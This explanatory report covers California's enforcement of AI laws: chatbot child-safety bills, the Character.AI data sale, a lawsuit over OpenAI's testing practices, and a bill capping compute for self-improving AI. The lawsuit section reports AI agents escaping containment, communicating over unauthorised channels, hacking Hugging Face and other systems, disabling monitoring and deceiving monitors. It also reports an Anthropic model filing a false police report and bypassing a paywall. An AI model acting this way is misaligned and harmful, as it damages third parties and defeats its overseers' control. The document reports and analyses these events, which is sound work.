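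Bauer-Kahan disagreed, telling Axios that educational tools would still have been legal (*California's next AI chatbots fight*, 2025). The dispute is about the meaning of "foreseeably capable". Users can get almost any language model to say something harmful, and developers know this. On a strict reading, no company could have offered a general chatbot to a child without legal risk, so Newsom's worry was reasonable. A court might have read the phrase more narrowly, but companies would not have known until it ruled.

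### From the ballot to Adam's Law

California voters can pass laws directly. A week after the veto, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media filed a ballot measure that reused much of AB 1064's language, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. In January 2026, the group and OpenAI jointly backed a different proposal, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. GovTech's *Statewide AI Safety Measure Emerges for California Youth* (2026) lists its main elements as age checks, limits on the use of minors' data, child-safety audits and more parental controls. The office's formal role was to prepare the title and summary that voters would see on petitions, a routine task that doesn't indicate support or opposition.

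Child safety groups objected to the measure's text and to an AI company helping to write its own rules. One of them, Children Now, said the measure had "numerous loopholes". Common Sense Media and OpenAI halted the campaign, and the legislature took up many of the same ideas in SB 1119, another Padilla bill. The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026.

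SB 1119 bears Adam Raine's name. It limits how long minors can talk to a chatbot and requires operators to alert parents when the chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). The June version of the bill set default limits of one hour per conversation and two hours a day, which only a parent could change, and required operators to alert parents with linked accounts within 12 hours. The legislature amended the bill again before passing it, so the final figures may differ.

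The law gives the attorney general a much larger role than SB 243 does. Padilla's summary of the bill that passed includes an incident reporting system, which the attorney general will oversee, and mandatory independent audits, with findings sent to the office. A digest published by CalMatters describes a narrower power, under which the attorney general may request an audit report "for cause". If that wording is in the final law, the office would need a reason for concern before it could see an audit.

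The June version also let public prosecutors seek up to $5,000 per child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. These amounts are two and six times the maximum penalty under the Unfair Competition Law. That version would also have required the attorney general to write the rules for audits by January 2028, a task that requires the expertise the AI program is supposed to build. The 2026-27 budget came before the law, so the 12 AI posts it funded were not for this work.

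OpenAI supported SB 1119, saying it combined strong protections with "continued access to useful AI tools". Groups representing other companies criticized the bill. A coalition led by the Chamber of Commerce called the June version too prescriptive, and American Innovators Network said it would cost startups disproportionately.

Newsom signed 12 other child-protection bills that week. One temporarily bans making or selling toys with companion chatbots for children under 16, after reports of AI plush toys that explained how to light matches and find knives (Wiener, 2026, *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology*).

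### Free speech

Character.AI has argued that the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech, protects what chatbots write. The company made this argument in a Florida lawsuit over the suicide of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, who had formed a romantic attachment to one of its characters. In May 2025 the judge rejected the defence and let the case continue as a claim about a defective product. The case then settled, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

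*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) gives companies some support, because the US Supreme Court generally treated a social media platform's editorial choices as protected even when an algorithm carries them out. A developer that carefully shapes its chatbot's answers could make a similar claim. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that protection may weaken as a system acts with less human direction. Developers are harder to compare to editors because they do not choose the individual sentences a chatbot sends to a child.

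Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor whom the privacy committee quotes, doubts that AI has free-speech rights of its own but accepts that restricting its output might violate people's rights. A teenager may want honest answers about depression or sexual health, but a company that fears penalties may have its chatbot refuse to discuss either subject. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raised a similar concern about a separate law signed the same day, which it said would cut young people off from social media's "essential information and experiences".

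The committee's staff answer that SB 1119 mostly targets content that would probably get an adult into legal trouble if they said it to a child. This argument is persuasive for sexual content and encouragement of suicide, but weaker for time limits, which also cut off harmless conversations. The staff also work for a committee chaired by Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1064 and co-authored a companion bill to SB 1119, so they were not neutral.

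An earlier case suggests that time limits could still survive a legal challenge. SB 976 is a California law that restricts addictive feeds and notifications for children. In September 2025, a federal appeals court let most of it take effect while a technology trade association challenged it. The court thought the challenge would probably fail, although some parts of the law remained blocked. But SB 976 regulates how platforms present content, and a chatbot's conversation is closer to speech.

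### The October lawsuits against OpenAI

California did not join the eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 over harm to users. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists the eight as Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bonta is not known to have said why he did not join.

Each state filed its own suit against OpenAI in its own courts, under its own consumer protection law. The states coordinated and shared lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. The states want penalties, damages and court orders to change the product. Some also want to restrict self-improving AI models,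 according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

Politics may partly explain why the office has brought no case about children. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) points out that all the suing states except Arizona have Republican attorneys general, and Bonta is a Democrat. Bonta was already investigating OpenAI, but that investigation and the November lawsuit concerned cybersecurity, so they do not explain the lack of a case about children.

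OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many competitors lacked, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stricter safeguards. The company said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". Its support for SB 1119 is consistent with that, though it also has an interest in rules that bind its competitors.

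### The Character.AI sale

On 24 November 2026, Bonta announced that he and 41 other attorneys general opposed the terms of Character.AI's bankruptcy sale. The company, which was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, had filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October and planned to sell its business in a court-supervised auction. The sale covered private chats from more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

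The chats include sexual exchanges and conversations about self-harm with characters presented as therapists or doctors. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* that the chats would come with users' internet addresses and the risk scores the company had given some users. The company's privacy policy had said, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." Jones (2026) reports in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that one of the company's "therapist" chatbots promised during a test by consumer groups that "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

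Bonta called the planned sale illegal under federal and California law. The coalition asked the court to reject the terms, or at least exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information. It also argued that no one could take over the platform without the safeguards that state companion chatbot laws require. In California, a new owner would have to follow SB 243 anyway, because the law applies to whoever operates the platform. The privacy objection mattered more, because the proposed contract did not limit how the buyer could use or resell the data (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*).

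The states also wanted the court to reject the lead bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed one day before Character.AI selected it. But after Character.AI disclosed that the investment firm Octave Advisors was behind the bidder, the judge approved it on the day Bonta announced the objection.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction. Its bid was worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a separate licence to some of the technology, but not the app or the chat histories, for $20 million.

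In an important concession, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that under-18s' accounts and data will not go to the buyer. It denied selling user data "to a data buyer" and said other users' information was moving with the platform so that they could keep their accounts and chats. It also said the buyer was committed to its safety and privacy standards.

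This gives the states much of what they wanted for children. But it may not cover children who registered as adults or people who used the app as minors and have since turned 18, although the coalition had objected to selling any chat that a user wrote as a minor. The sale still includes roughly 19 million other accounts and the AI models, which Jones argues the company may have built partly from data it had no right to collect.

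The states' objection was still pending on 3 December. Judge Brendan Shannon had to approve the sale, and a hearing was scheduled for 7 and 8 December. Character.AI expected to complete the sale around the end of the month.

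## Why did California sue OpenAI?

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over how the company tests AI models before release. The state alleges that OpenAI knew its safeguards were weak, assured the public that they were strong, and lost control of AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers. The best-known case is the July attack on Hugging Face. The attorney general's office also complains that OpenAI handed over very little in response to its subpoenas. OpenAI responds that every major AI developer faces the same problem.

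### The restructuring memorandum

The attorney general's office was already familiar with OpenAI before the attack. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later developed the business that sells ChatGPT under the nonprofit's control. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to restructure that business so that investors could hold ordinary shares, and it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. The nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, but it built up its assets in California, so long-standing precedent gives California's attorney general a say in what happens to them.

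The review ended in October 2025 with a memorandum of understanding that set out Bonta's conditions for not objecting. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business, now OpenAI Group PBC, through the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors must disregard shareholders' interests and consider only OpenAI's mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits humanity. A Foundation committee oversees the safety of the business's models and can stop a release. OpenAI also agreed to work on reducing risks to teenagers and others, and to tell the attorney general's office in advance about major governance changes.

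The memorandum kept the office in touch with OpenAI but left it with less leverage than it had during the review. Until October 2025, Bonta could hold up a deal worth many billions of dollars. After the deal closed, he could object only by writing letters or going to court. The memorandum also deals mostly with who makes decisions at OpenAI and sets no technical standard for running experiments securely. The committee's clearest power is to stop a release, which did not help in July because OpenAI had not released the models that attacked Hugging Face.

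The lawsuit does not appear to rest on the memorandum, since the caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites no charity law. But the state sued the Foundation as well as the business, probably because the Foundation controls the business and has a committee that is supposed to oversee safety. The other defendants are "Does 1-100", placeholders for people or companies the state may identify later.

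### The Midas Project complaint

In February 2026, about a week before Bonta named the AI program, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the extra safeguards required by its own Preparedness Framework. The framework is OpenAI's policy for handling dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had rated the model "high" in cybersecurity capability, a level that calls for added safeguards, including some against a model that deceives or works against its developer. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so if the group was right, OpenAI had broken the law within weeks of its taking effect.

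OpenAI denied the allegation. The company said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had intended the extra safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it didn't think this model could do.

The office told Fortune magazine that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Prosecutors give this answer about almost everything, so the office may still have looked into the complaint, though it has announced no action since. The dispute shows that a company can defend itself by pointing to an unclear sentence in its own framework.

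### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped the closed environment where OpenAI was testing them, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The attack lasted about two and a half days. According to *OpenAI lost control of AI agents over 80 times, California alleges* (Arntz, 2026), the state says that about 1,200 agents communicated through a channel OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The state counts roughly 17,600 hostile actions. Hugging Face's security team then spent two weeks working full time on repairs.

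OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" on 21 July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days after it happened, when Hugging Face told it. This is probably the most damaging fact in the case, because OpenAI doesn't dispute it. A single escape can be bad luck, but a company that watches its agents continuously should not need the victim to tell it that hundreds of them are attacking.

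In September OpenAI published the first reports under a new disclosure framework, describing six more incidents of agents behaving in ways it had not intended (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). On 25 September it announced that it had paused training of its most capable models. The pause ended on 1 October (Headwaters Wire, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites*, 2026).

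### The subpoena and the missing records

By September the office had opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The California Department of Justice said it was also monitoring whether the rest of the AI industry was complying with state law. The department served its subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September, the day before the pause ended.

OpenAI's response did not satisfy the office. The state says it received a "smattering" of public information, some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages in which OpenAI had described some of the incidents to outsiders in general terms. It also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". OpenAI says it has dealt "constructively" with the office.

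This dispute is hard to judge from outside. Only 47 days passed between the subpoena and the lawsuit, and large companies often spend longer negotiating over what to hand over. Facebook's dispute with the same office lasted more than a year. OpenAI might also have had a good reason to hold back some records, such as those describing weaknesses that other organisations had not yet fixed. However, the complaint refers to "subpoenas", and the office has announced only one, so the exchange may have started earlier. And if blog posts made up much of what OpenAI sent, it did not try very hard to comply.

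The lawsuit is partly a way for the office to find out what happened. The office could have asked a court to enforce the subpoena, but it isn't known to have done so. Suing gives it a more powerful way to get the same records, because each side in a lawsuit can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can penalise a party that refuses. The state makes its allegations "based on information and belief", a standard legal phrase for facts the person suing believes but doesn't know at first hand. Much of what it cites comes from OpenAI's own statements.

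The complaint also gives the best clue so far to which section does the office's AI work. It lists eight lawyers, beginning with Nicklas Akers, the longtime head of the Consumer Protection Section, which advertised for technology lawyers in March. No public document shows whether any of the eight belongs to the AI program, or whether the program's technical staff helped with the case.

### What the state alleges

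The state makes two claims, which rely on largely the same facts. The claim under the Unfair Competition Law is about how OpenAI ran its business, including what it told people, and the public nuisance claim is about the danger its testing creates for everyone else.

The first alleged failure is in containment. OpenAI builds safeguards into the models it releases, but the state says it "deliberately omits or removes these protections" from models it is still training or testing. Developers have a legitimate reason to do this, because they can't test how dangerous a model might be if it refuses dangerous requests. The state argues more persuasively that a company that removes a model's safeguards needs stronger containment, and alleges that OpenAI tested its models in an environment the company knew was flawed.

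The second is in monitoring. According to Arntz, the state alleges that OpenAI promised continuous monitoring but did not check its models' reasoning (the working-out they write before acting) in real time in the environments where the trouble started. OpenAI also allegedly ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the July attack, that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. If staff saw the signs and carried on, the conduct was willful and a judge could set a higher penalty. If nobody saw them, OpenAI was careless, which is harder to reconcile with the claim that it acted "knowingly".

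The state then argues that the July incident was not isolated. OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 28 of these incidents, according to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026), although another count puts the number at 27. The state mentions attacks on databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases holding health records. In one case, agents attacked OpenAI itself and gained administrator-level access to some of its critical systems.

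The figure of 80 calls for some caution because nobody has published a list of the incidents or the definition OpenAI used. Some may have involved an agent that made a single unauthorised connection and did nothing with it. A company that looks hard for failures will also find more of them. Even so, the gap between 80 and 28 matters, because the public had heard of only about a third of the incidents OpenAI knew about.

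The state blames all of this on a culture that put growth ahead of safety. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, reports the state's view that talk of "rogue" AI is science fiction and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". This is a sensible way to argue the case, because OpenAI would look unlucky if the agents were new and unpredictable. The state therefore presents them as dangerous equipment that the company failed to secure.

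### What the state wants

California wants a judge to order OpenAI to test its models more safely and to remove the continuing danger, which lawyers call abating the nuisance. It also seeks civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to restore money that people and organisations lost.

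The maximum penalty depends on what a judge counts as a violation. If both defendants are liable, it would be $400,000 for 80 incidents or $88 million for 17,600 hostile actions.

The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made from the practices. Private plaintiffs generally can't get this remedy, called disgorgement, under the Unfair Competition Law, but a 2023 state law, AB 1366, lets the attorney general seek it. It will be difficult to apply here because OpenAI was not selling the experimental models when they attacked Hugging Face. The state would have to work out how much the company gained from weak testing, perhaps by estimating what it saved on security or earned by releasing later models sooner.

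The order about testing matters more to the state than the money. A fine of a few million dollars would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size, but a court order could slow its research.

### Why is SB 53 missing?

According to Headwaters Wire, California alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own Preparedness Framework because it never set up the continuous monitoring the framework called for. SB 53 therefore seems like the obvious law for this case. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, 400 times the maximum under the Unfair Competition Law.

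But the caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials abate a public nuisance. The introduction doesn't mention SB 53 either, and the penalties the state seeks are those of the Unfair Competition Law. SB 53 is therefore very unlikely to be a separate claim. The state could still use a breach of SB 53 as an example of an "unlawful" business practice, but the lower Unfair Competition Law penalty would apply.

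The office is not known to have explained why it sued under the Unfair Competition Law rather than SB 53. One plausible reason is that SB 53 excuses a misleading safety statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, while the Unfair Competition Law has no such exception. Another is that SB 53 focuses on catastrophes, and the agents caused nothing close to one. A third is that the penalty clause in SB 53 provides only for monetary penalties, while the office wants to change how OpenAI runs its tests.

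The state had good reasons to bring the two older claims, but it most likely left out a third, under SB 53, because it lacked evidence. To show that OpenAI broke its framework, the office would need to know what monitoring was running on which models and when, and it says OpenAI withheld records of that sort. After the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex, it would also expect OpenAI to dispute what the framework meant. Courts usually let plaintiffs amend their complaints, so the office could add an SB 53 claim once it has seen the documents.

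### What harm did the public suffer?

The best-documented harm is to Hugging Face, which lost two weeks of its security team's time. The state alleges that agents broke into city, state and federal agencies, schools and small businesses, according to Focal News. The main news reports on the lawsuit mention no deaths, injuries or leaks of Californians' private information.

The amount of harm matters fairly little to the unfair competition claim, which requires no proof of loss, although small losses would mean little restitution and probably a lower penalty. Harm is central to the nuisance claim because the state has to show a real interference with rights that many people share.

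The state's main answer is that the public is already paying, and that people who use computers should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from a company's unsafe experiments. This argument has some merit, because OpenAI benefits from testing quickly while exposing strangers to some of the risk. But every organisation with a website already has to defend itself against human hackers, and it would be very hard to say how much OpenAI's agents added to the expense.

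*Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) shows how California's courts might approach the question. A former Intel employee had sent thousands of critical emails to the company's staff, and Intel claimed this was a trespass on its computers. The California Supreme Court disagreed because the emails had neither damaged the system nor stopped it working properly. The time Intel's staff spent on them did not count as damage. The legal claim was different, and Hamidi, unlike OpenAI's agents, had not broken through any security. But the case suggests that a judge will want to know what happened to each computer, and that an incident in which an agent looked at something and left may count for little.

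The state also relies on harm that has not happened yet, saying that any product or service that uses a computer or the internet "could be at risk in a future loss-of-control event". Courts can order someone to stop a dangerous activity before it hurts anyone if harm is likely enough. OpenAI's own publications support the state's case. Boone reports that Bonta cites an October disclosure that agents used inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and a research report a month later finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

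### Are safety promises a kind of advertising?

Most of OpenAI's statements about testing appeared in places such as safety frameworks and blog posts, which few ChatGPT users read, rather than in advertisements. This may be why the state did not sue under the false advertising law and relies instead on the Unfair Competition Law, which covers deceptive business practices more generally.

The most useful precedent is *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). In the 1990s Nike answered criticism of its Asian factories with press releases and letters about how well it treated workers. Marc Kasky, a Californian, sued, saying the statements were false. Nike replied that they were part of a public debate and protected by the First Amendment. The California Supreme Court ruled for Kasky by four votes to three, holding that a company's factual statements to potential customers about its own operations are commercial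 speech, which the state can penalise if it is misleading. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it without a decision, and the parties settled.

OpenAI's statements about its testing fit that description fairly well. They are factual claims about its own operations, and some business customers surely read them before trusting OpenAI with their data. But the state will need to choose specific statements, because one like "We take safety seriously" is too vague to be false. If OpenAI promised to monitor certain tests continuously, its records should show whether it did.

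OpenAI could reasonably reply that its framework described plans and goals, that readers understood this, and that it never hid how its models behave. Bonta says that OpenAI's models "cheat on tasks" and try to deceive their monitors, but developers have published many such findings about their own models, and he acknowledges in the complaint that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The deception claim is therefore strongest on containment and monitoring, where outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's own statements.

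Even a good deception claim would not cover the attack on Hugging Face, because the company would have suffered the same attack if OpenAI had never published anything about safety. For the attack itself, the state needs the nuisance claim or the ban on "unfair" practices.

### Does nuisance law fit AI research?

California's definition of a nuisance includes obstructing the free use of property, and Arntz explains that the state applies this to a community's ability to use its computers safely. This application is new but not absurd, since judges have long treated explosives stored too close to houses as a possible nuisance, even though mines and builders need explosives.

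The case is easier in one respect than earlier nuisance suits over products, because OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face while running in OpenAI's tests. In the earlier suits, other people came between the company and the harm. Lead paint companies sold their paint to people who put it on walls, and doctors prescribed the opioid makers' drugs to patients.

The harder question is whether the interference was substantial and unreasonable, as the California Supreme Court required in *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), a case about a street gang in San José. Whether it was unreasonable depends largely on whether the harm outweighed the social value of the defendant's conduct. Testing dangerous models is valuable because developers learn what a model can do before millions of people use it, and SB 53 itself requires large developers to assess dangerous capabilities.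 OpenAI can argue that treating such tests as a nuisance would lead developers to run fewer of them.

The state can accept all of that and still win, because it objects to unmonitored tests in an insecure environment, and a secure test would provide nearly all of the same value. The argument would be weaker if the most capable models could not be tested securely. The choice might then be between risky tests and no tests, and a judge in San Francisco would be deciding a much broader question than whether one company was careless.

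The state must also show that the nuisance affected many people at once. A judge might see 80 incidents with different victims as 80 private disputes, so the state treats the danger to everyone online as the nuisance and the incidents as proof of it. No California appeals court is known to have accepted that reasoning for computers, so the nuisance claim is risky. The unfair competition claim is safer, at least on monitoring.

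If California won, someone would have to write an order saying how a company must contain an AI agent, and someone would have to check that the company obeyed. Most judges cannot do that alone. The attorney general's office would need people who understand the subject, which is the best practical argument for the expertise Bonta said in February that he was building.

### "Every major AI lab"

According to Boone, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that California seemed to "single out" one company for a problem that all the big AI developers have found. OpenAI says that since July it has published a technical report and an independent one, notified the organisations affected, strengthened safeguards across its research systems, and set up its framework for disclosing further incidents.

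OpenAI is right that the problem is wider. Days before California sued, four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, filed their own unfair competition case in the same court against Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX's AI business and OpenAI. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites reports that several companies were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of similar events. Its examples include an OpenAI agent's attempt to hack a university's digital library in New Mexico and a false report that an Anthropic model submitted to the Philadelphia police. Johnson notes that the testing group METR and others have told Congress that many leading companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test.

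But common practice is a weak legal defence. A company that breaks the law isn't excused because others break it too. Common practice has some bearing on what counts as reasonable care, but courts don't let an industry set its own standard. The classic American example is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for going to sea without working radios, although most tugboat owners did the same. On the known facts, OpenAI's case also stands out because of the scale of the July attack and because the victim noticed it first.

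The office's role matters because the attorney general, unlike the advocacy groups that have sued, can sue without having suffered a loss. The groups will have difficulty showing a loss of their own because no agent attacked them.

OpenAI's better argument is that the lawsuit could discourage disclosure. The state has built much of its case from what OpenAI published or admitted, including the figure of 80, so other companies may conclude that it is safest to look for fewer incidents and write less down. The office would answer that it is not punishing openness, because OpenAI disclosed only about a third of the incidents and then refused to describe the rest. Both points have merit. A settlement that required regular reporting might satisfy the office and would at least reward candour, though OpenAI would want the same duty to apply to its competitors.

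### Is Anthropic next?

Around the time of the subpoena, Bonta said at TheWrap's conference that his office was looking "very closely" at Anthropic as well as OpenAI. By early December, the office had announced no formal investigation, subpoena or lawsuit involving Anthropic. "Looking" could mean anything from reading the news to exchanging letters with the company's lawyers.

Anthropic has also had incidents. Besides the false tip in Philadelphia, the advocacy groups' complaint says its model Claude got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. These incidents seem less serious than a two-day attack by 700 agents, but the legal theory in the OpenAI case does not depend on an incident's scale. If unsafe testing is a public nuisance, or if promising careful monitoring is deceptive when nobody is monitoring, that applies to any developer. The office otherwise has less leverage over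 Anthropic, because Anthropic has not signed a memorandum with Bonta.

A second case would do much to counter the accusation that California has singled out one company. It would also stretch a small staff, since the budget funds only 12 new posts for AI laws and the OpenAI case already lists eight lawyers.

### The case since November

In the office's latest known statement, a newsletter of 22 November, Bonta wrote that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). As of early December, there was no known court response from OpenAI and no known ruling. This is unsurprising, because a defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving the complaint, and the two sides often agree to extend the deadline.

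OpenAI may well respond first with a demurrer, a request to dismiss claims arguing that they would fail even if everything the state alleges were true. The nuisance claim is the obvious target. The judge would only have to decide whether an AI experiment that escapes onto the internet can be a public nuisance, not what happened in July.

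## What new powers is the attorney general asking for?

Attorney General Bonta wants California to limit how much computing power the leading AI labs can devote to using AI to build better AI. On 7 December 2026, three weeks after suing OpenAI, he and Senator Josh Becker launched the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would create such a limit. Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, would get most of the new power. Bonta's role under the bill is unclear, as is whether his AI program helped write it.

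### The bill

According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), Bonta is sponsoring the bill with two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Only legislators can introduce bills in California, so a sponsor is an outside person or group that asks a legislator to introduce one and usually helps draft it. Bonta is not known to have requested or helped draft SB 69.

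The bill's stated aim is to make sure AI safety keeps pace with innovation, according to Senator Josh Becker's *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* calls the proposed limits "speed limits".

The bill deals with recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to build better AI that can then help build the next version. The term has no settled definition. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes a model designing its successor "without human input". Focal News leaves out that condition, so its description also covers labs where staff choose the goals and approve the results. Companies already use AI to train new models, so the bill's definition will determine whether the cap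 affects current work or only something that hasn't happened yet.

The known details come from news coverage, not the bill's text, and news outlets disagree even about the bill's name. KFI AM 640's *California Lawmakers to Consider Legislation to Put Guardrails on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls it the Frontier AI Safety Act.

### A standing cap or an emergency power?

On 7 December, Focal News reported that companies would face a cap on the share of computing power they devote to self-improvement and would have to wait before using new models internally to train others. Cal OES would review and adjust both limits every quarter.

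A day later, the same outlet, The San Francisco Focal, reported that Cal OES could step in after a finding that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. The process might include working with companies on alternatives. Otherwise, Cal OES could limit research on frontier models, restrict the use of AI to automate AI research, require developers to spend a percentage of their computing power on reducing risk, and delay the internal use of new models.

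A standing cap would apply from the day the law took effect, but Cal OES might never use a conditional power. Both descriptions could be accurate if the bill sets starting limits and lets Cal OES tighten them after such a finding.

Becker said the bill would cover the five labs moving fastest, but did not name them. SB 53 has fixed thresholds for computing and revenue, so a company can work out for itself whether the law applies. Whether a lab is in the top five depends on what its rivals do, and someone has to decide what "fastest" means. The sixth lab would have no cap, which would give it a good reason to stay out of the top five.

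### How a cap would work

No percentage or formula has been reported. To apply a cap, the state would have to define a lab's total computing power and decide which part of it counts as self-improvement. An invented example shows how much depends on those definitions. Suppose a lab uses 100 million chip-hours in a month, where a chip-hour is one AI chip running for an hour:

- 50 million to answer customers' requests
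- 25 million to train its next model
- 12 million for experiments that AI agents design
- 3 million to run those agents while they plan and write code
- 6 million for experiments that its staff design
- 4 million for safety research

| What counts as self-improvement (invented figures) | Share of all computing | Share without customers' requests |
|---|---|---|
| Running the agents | 3% | 6% |
| Running the agents and their experiments | 15% | 30% |
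| All of that and training the next model | 40% | 80% |

Under a cap of 10% of all computing, the lab complies easily if only the agents' running time counts, but exceeds the cap if their experiments count too. If training the new model also counts, because the agents helped design it, the lab is at four times the limit.

Leaving customers' requests out of the total doubles every share, but it would treat companies more evenly. If the total includes them, a lab with a huge chatbot business can do far more self-improvement than a lab with few customers.

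If the agents' experiments count and the total includes customer use, the lab could comply by moving 5 million chip-hours from those experiments to other work. It could also keep the experiments and expand everything else until its total reached 150 million chip-hours, since 15 million is 10% of that. A percentage cap therefore does not stop the amount of computing used for self-improvement from growing. If the lab's total rose by 20% in a quarter, the amount allowed would rise from 10 million to 12 million chip-hours. Cal OES would have to lower the cap to about 8.3% to keep the amount at 10 million, which may be one reason for the quarterly reviews.

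The waiting period would slow the cycle more directly. If a lab took three months to produce each model and then had to wait a month before using it to train the next, it might produce three models a year instead of four. These figures are also invented, and the real delay would probably be shorter because the lab could keep working with its older model. But the lab and outside evaluators would have an extra month to test the new model.

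### Who would check the figures?

Each lab would publish a monthly report on its most advanced models, showing how much computing power went to safety and how much to making models more capable. Independent evaluators would verify the reports. Becker said the cost was still undecided.

The total is fairly easy to check, because an evaluator can compare it with electricity use, cloud bills and the number of chips in a data centre. The split between categories is much harder to check, because it depends on what each computing job was for, and the lab's own engineers would normally label the jobs. An evaluator would have to sample the jobs, read the code and find out whether a person or an AI agent had designed each experiment. Some work also belongs in two categories. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful, and a lab close to its cap would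 be tempted to call all of it safety research.

Other bills could give evaluators better access. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) describes the separate Assure Act, which would also extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to model development. Auditors inside a lab could inspect its computing records directly instead of relying on a monthly summary.

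### The attorney general's role

News reports on the bill do not say who would enforce it or what the penalties would be. The attorney general is the obvious candidate to enforce it, because only he can seek civil penalties under SB 53. Even if the bill named no enforcer, his office could probably treat a violation as an unlawful business practice under the Unfair Competition Law. The penalty per violation under that law is far lower than under SB 53, but a court could also order a lab to cut its spending on self-improvement.

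The monthly reports would help the office because they would be public, unlike the incident reports that go to Cal OES under SB 53. Each lab would make a new statement every month, and a false one could itself be a deceptive practice. To prove that a figure was false, the office's lawyers would need help from people who can interpret a data centre's records, which is the sort of expertise the AI program is meant to build.

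At the launch, Bonta also said his office was investigating xAI's Grok and monitoring compliance with SB 53. It was his first known comment on the Grok investigation since February.

### Limiting research before any harm

The cases against xAI and OpenAI concern past events, while the bill would limit research that has not hurt anyone. Its cap would be the same for all labs, however careful they are.

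A lawsuit filed after harm has occurred lets a judge see what went wrong and who was hurt. But it is a poor remedy for a disaster too large to repair, which is what the bill's supporters fear.

Bonta supports the bill as a way to address the problems behind the OpenAI lawsuit, according to The San Francisco Focal. The bill's connection to those problems is fairly weak. A cap on computing power would not have made the test environment that OpenAI's agents escaped in July more secure, and a lab could use just 1% of its computing power for self-improvement and still lose control of an agent. Outside verification and a delay before internal use might have helped, but only if someone had used the time to check the lab's security.

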